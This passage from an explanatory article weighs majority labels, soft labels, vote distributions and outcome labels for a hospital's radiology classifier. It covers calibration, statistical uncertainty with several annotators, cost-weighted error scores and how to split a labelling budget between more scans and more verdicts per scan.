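The temperatures in the last column come from votes on the tuning scans, and those in the middle column come from outcomes. Before temperature scaling, the majority label looks better for estimating risk and much worse for forecasting opinion. Scaling makes the two targets nearly equal on both tasks, so most of the difference between them was in overall confidence.

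The soft-label model's one-point lead in accuracy, a difference of three scans, is also too small to trust. At 84% accuracy, the standard error on 300 cases is √(0.84 × 0.16/300) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points.

Both models judged the same scans, so the developer can compare them more precisely by looking only at the scans where one was right and the other wrong. Suppose the soft-label model alone is right on 15 scans and the majority-label model alone on 12. The standard error of the difference is then √27/300, or 1.7 points, which is still larger than the one-point lead. If the models continue to differ on 9% of scans, the developer would need about 3,600 outcomes before a one-point lead was twice its standard error. With 300 outcomes, the lead would have to be about 3.5 points.

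Testing whether a model passes can require fewer items than ranking several models. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for testing whether a language model can stand in for human annotators, recommends at least 100 items. Models that passed with 300 items usually also passed with about 100, but the scores used to compare models needed more items to stabilize.

Votes need more caution than outcomes, because one radiologist's habits affect every scan they read. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this dependence by simulating comparisons between a model that imitated the annotators perfectly and a copy with 30% of its answers randomly altered. On conversations rated for safety, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they resampled annotators separately for each item, and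 0.045 when they kept each annotator's ratings together across items. On toxic comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of verdicts needed from 500 to 2,500.

The hospital's developer should therefore resample radiologists as well as scans when estimating the uncertainty of the vote-based scores. With only five radiologists, even that estimate will be rough. If one target scores best in all five rounds, that is more reassuring than a small p-value calculated as if the 600 verdicts were independent.

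### Why a better match to the panel may not improve decisions

Log loss against votes rewards a model for predicting the panel's exact split, even where the split makes no difference to the decision. Suppose 60% of radiologists would say a scan shows a tumour, and the hospital follows up any scan to which the model gives more than a 50% chance of one. An output of 45% is 15 points from the vote share and gets a better log loss than an output of 95%, which is 35 points away. But only the output of 95% leads to a follow-up, which is the decision the majority would have made.

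*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* proposes scoring the decisions themselves, with a cost for each error that depends on the panel's margin:

cost of an error = |ln((yes votes + 1)/(no votes + 1))|

The penalty for a wrong answer is ln 6 = 1.79 on a 5–0 case, 0.92 on a 4–1 case and 0.29 on a 3–2 case. The normalized excess cost is the total penalty for a model's errors divided by the total penalty for getting every case wrong. On the hospital's 300 test scans, a model that disagrees with the majority on 30 has an error rate of 10%. Its normalized excess cost is 3.3% if all 30 are 3–2 cases and 20.6% if all 30 are unanimous.

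In the paper's tests, a simple model that flagged toxic comments had an error rate of 5.3% but a normalized excess cost of only 1.8%, because most of its errors were on comments that annotators disagreed on. The two measures usually agreed on which method did better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.98. Giving costly cases more weight in training didn't reliably help. It lowered the normalized excess cost from 4.2% to 3.6% on photos of injured turkeys but raised it from 10.4% to 11.1% on photos of plants. The experiments didn't include soft labels, so we can't use them to rank the three targets.

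Basing costs on votes also assumes that a unanimous panel is right. On the nine scans where all five radiologists were wrong, a model that gave the correct answer would incur the highest cost. The paper warns that unanimity can reflect bias, and allows costs from outside the panel to replace those based on votes.

If the hospital knows the patients' outcomes, it can count the harm directly. Suppose a missed tumour does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. A model with 20 misses and 25 false alarms then has a harm score of 205 (20 × 9 + 25), and one with 10 misses and 60 false alarms has a score of 150. The second model does less harm, although it makes 70 errors instead of 45.

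### More cases or more verdicts

The hospital paid for 10,000 verdicts. It could have bought one verdict on each of 10,000 scans instead, or 50 on each of 200 scans. The best number of verdicts per scan depends on whether they are for training or testing, and on what each new scan costs.

The most recent evidence on the value of an extra verdict comes from Wen, Zhang and Tan's *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026). They used three collections of dialogue in which three people had labelled the emotion in each line. They held out each person in turn and predicted that person's label from the others'. On the first collection, knowing one other label reduced the log loss by 0.583, and knowing a second reduced it by another 0.221. In all three collections, the second label reduced the loss by between 30% and 40% as much as the first.

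For training, a standard calculation from survey sampling shows what decides the split. Suppose the model has to learn the average share of yes verdicts among scans that look alike. Let *a* be the variance of verdicts on the same scan, *b* the variance of the true share from scan to scan, and *c* the cost of obtaining a scan, measured in verdicts. The most efficient number of verdicts per scan is then

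√(*c* × *a*/*b*)

If the shares average 60% with a standard deviation of 20 points, *b* is 0.04 and *a* is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.20. If a new scan costs as much as five verdicts, the best number of verdicts per scan is √25, or five. If scans are free, one verdict per scan is best. Five verdicts on each of 2,000 scans, or 10,000 in total, teach the model only as much about the average share as single verdicts on 6,000 scans.

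If each scan has only one verdict, the three targets are identical. The developer then can't spot unanimous mistakes or use voting to remove individual slips before training.

Direct training comparisons have not produced a simple rule for choosing between more items and more labels per item. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) compared labeling more images with labeling the same images repeatedly when training networks to locate objects, including findings on chest X-rays. Repeated labels sometimes helped when the budget was small, but the researchers couldn't predict when. Kohli regards the best split between items and annotators as an open question.

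More studies have looked at test sets, where the choice between more cases and more verdicts per case depends on the measure. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more cases for testing agreement with the majority, and more verdicts per case for testing a match to the range of opinion. They base this on simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). On every dataset, at least one measure could separate a good model from a corrupted copy with 1,000 verdicts or fewer in total, usually with more than ten per case.

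The later simulations that tracked each annotator give less clear-cut results. The table shows the smallest budgets needed to detect the model with 30% of its answers altered.

| Data | Measure | Verdicts in total | Verdicts per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation safety | Accuracy against the majority | 5,000 | 40 |
| Conversation safety | Average gap in vote shares | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxic comments | Accuracy against the majority | 2,500 | 1 |
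| Toxic comments | Average gap in vote shares | 1,000 | 20 |

Altering 30% of the answers is a large change. With 20% altered, even 50,000 verdicts weren't enough to detect the difference in accuracy on the conversations. The simulations probably also overstate the value of many verdicts per case. Each model gave as many answers to a case as there were human verdicts, so extra verdicts also made the models' own shares more precise. A classifier that outputs probabilities wouldn't gain this benefit, because its shares don't have to be estimated from repeated answers.

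Older work also favours more cases over more ratings per case when the aim is only to rank systems. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), one rating on each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents.

If the hospital could start again with plenty of scans and access to more radiologists, it could buy one verdict on each of 7,000 training scans and ten on each of 300 test scans. That would suit a model meant to predict expert opinion. If the hospital wanted correct answers, it would do better to spend some of the money on collecting outcomes, since no number of verdicts would have exposed the nine unanimous mistakes.

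### From situation to target

| Situation | Target to try first | Signs that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user needs one answer, and the developer knows little about how the experts err | Majority label | The model is nearly certain on cases that divide new experts, or a rare condition disappears from its answers |
| Examples are scarce, and each has several careful verdicts | Soft label | The model does worse on outcomes than one trained on majority labels, or careless voters have shifted the shares |
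| The user needs a risk estimate | Soft label, recalibrated on outcomes | Among cases given a 20% risk, the condition turns out to be much more or less common than 20% |
| The user wants to know how experts would split | Full distribution, from raw vote shares or single verdicts | Strong label smoothing identifies contested cases equally well, or the score drops sharply on held-out experts |
| The same experts regularly dissent, or different experts judge different cases | Full distribution, with an output for each expert | The outputs barely differ between experts, or experts with few verdicts get erratic predictions |
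| Experts overlook faint signs but accept them once a colleague points them out | Adjudicated label, at least for tuning and testing | A second panel settles on different answers, or the senior member always prevails |
| Unanimous votes are wrong more often than independent errors predict | Outcome label, after training on the panel's votes | The model agrees with the panel more often than the panel is right |
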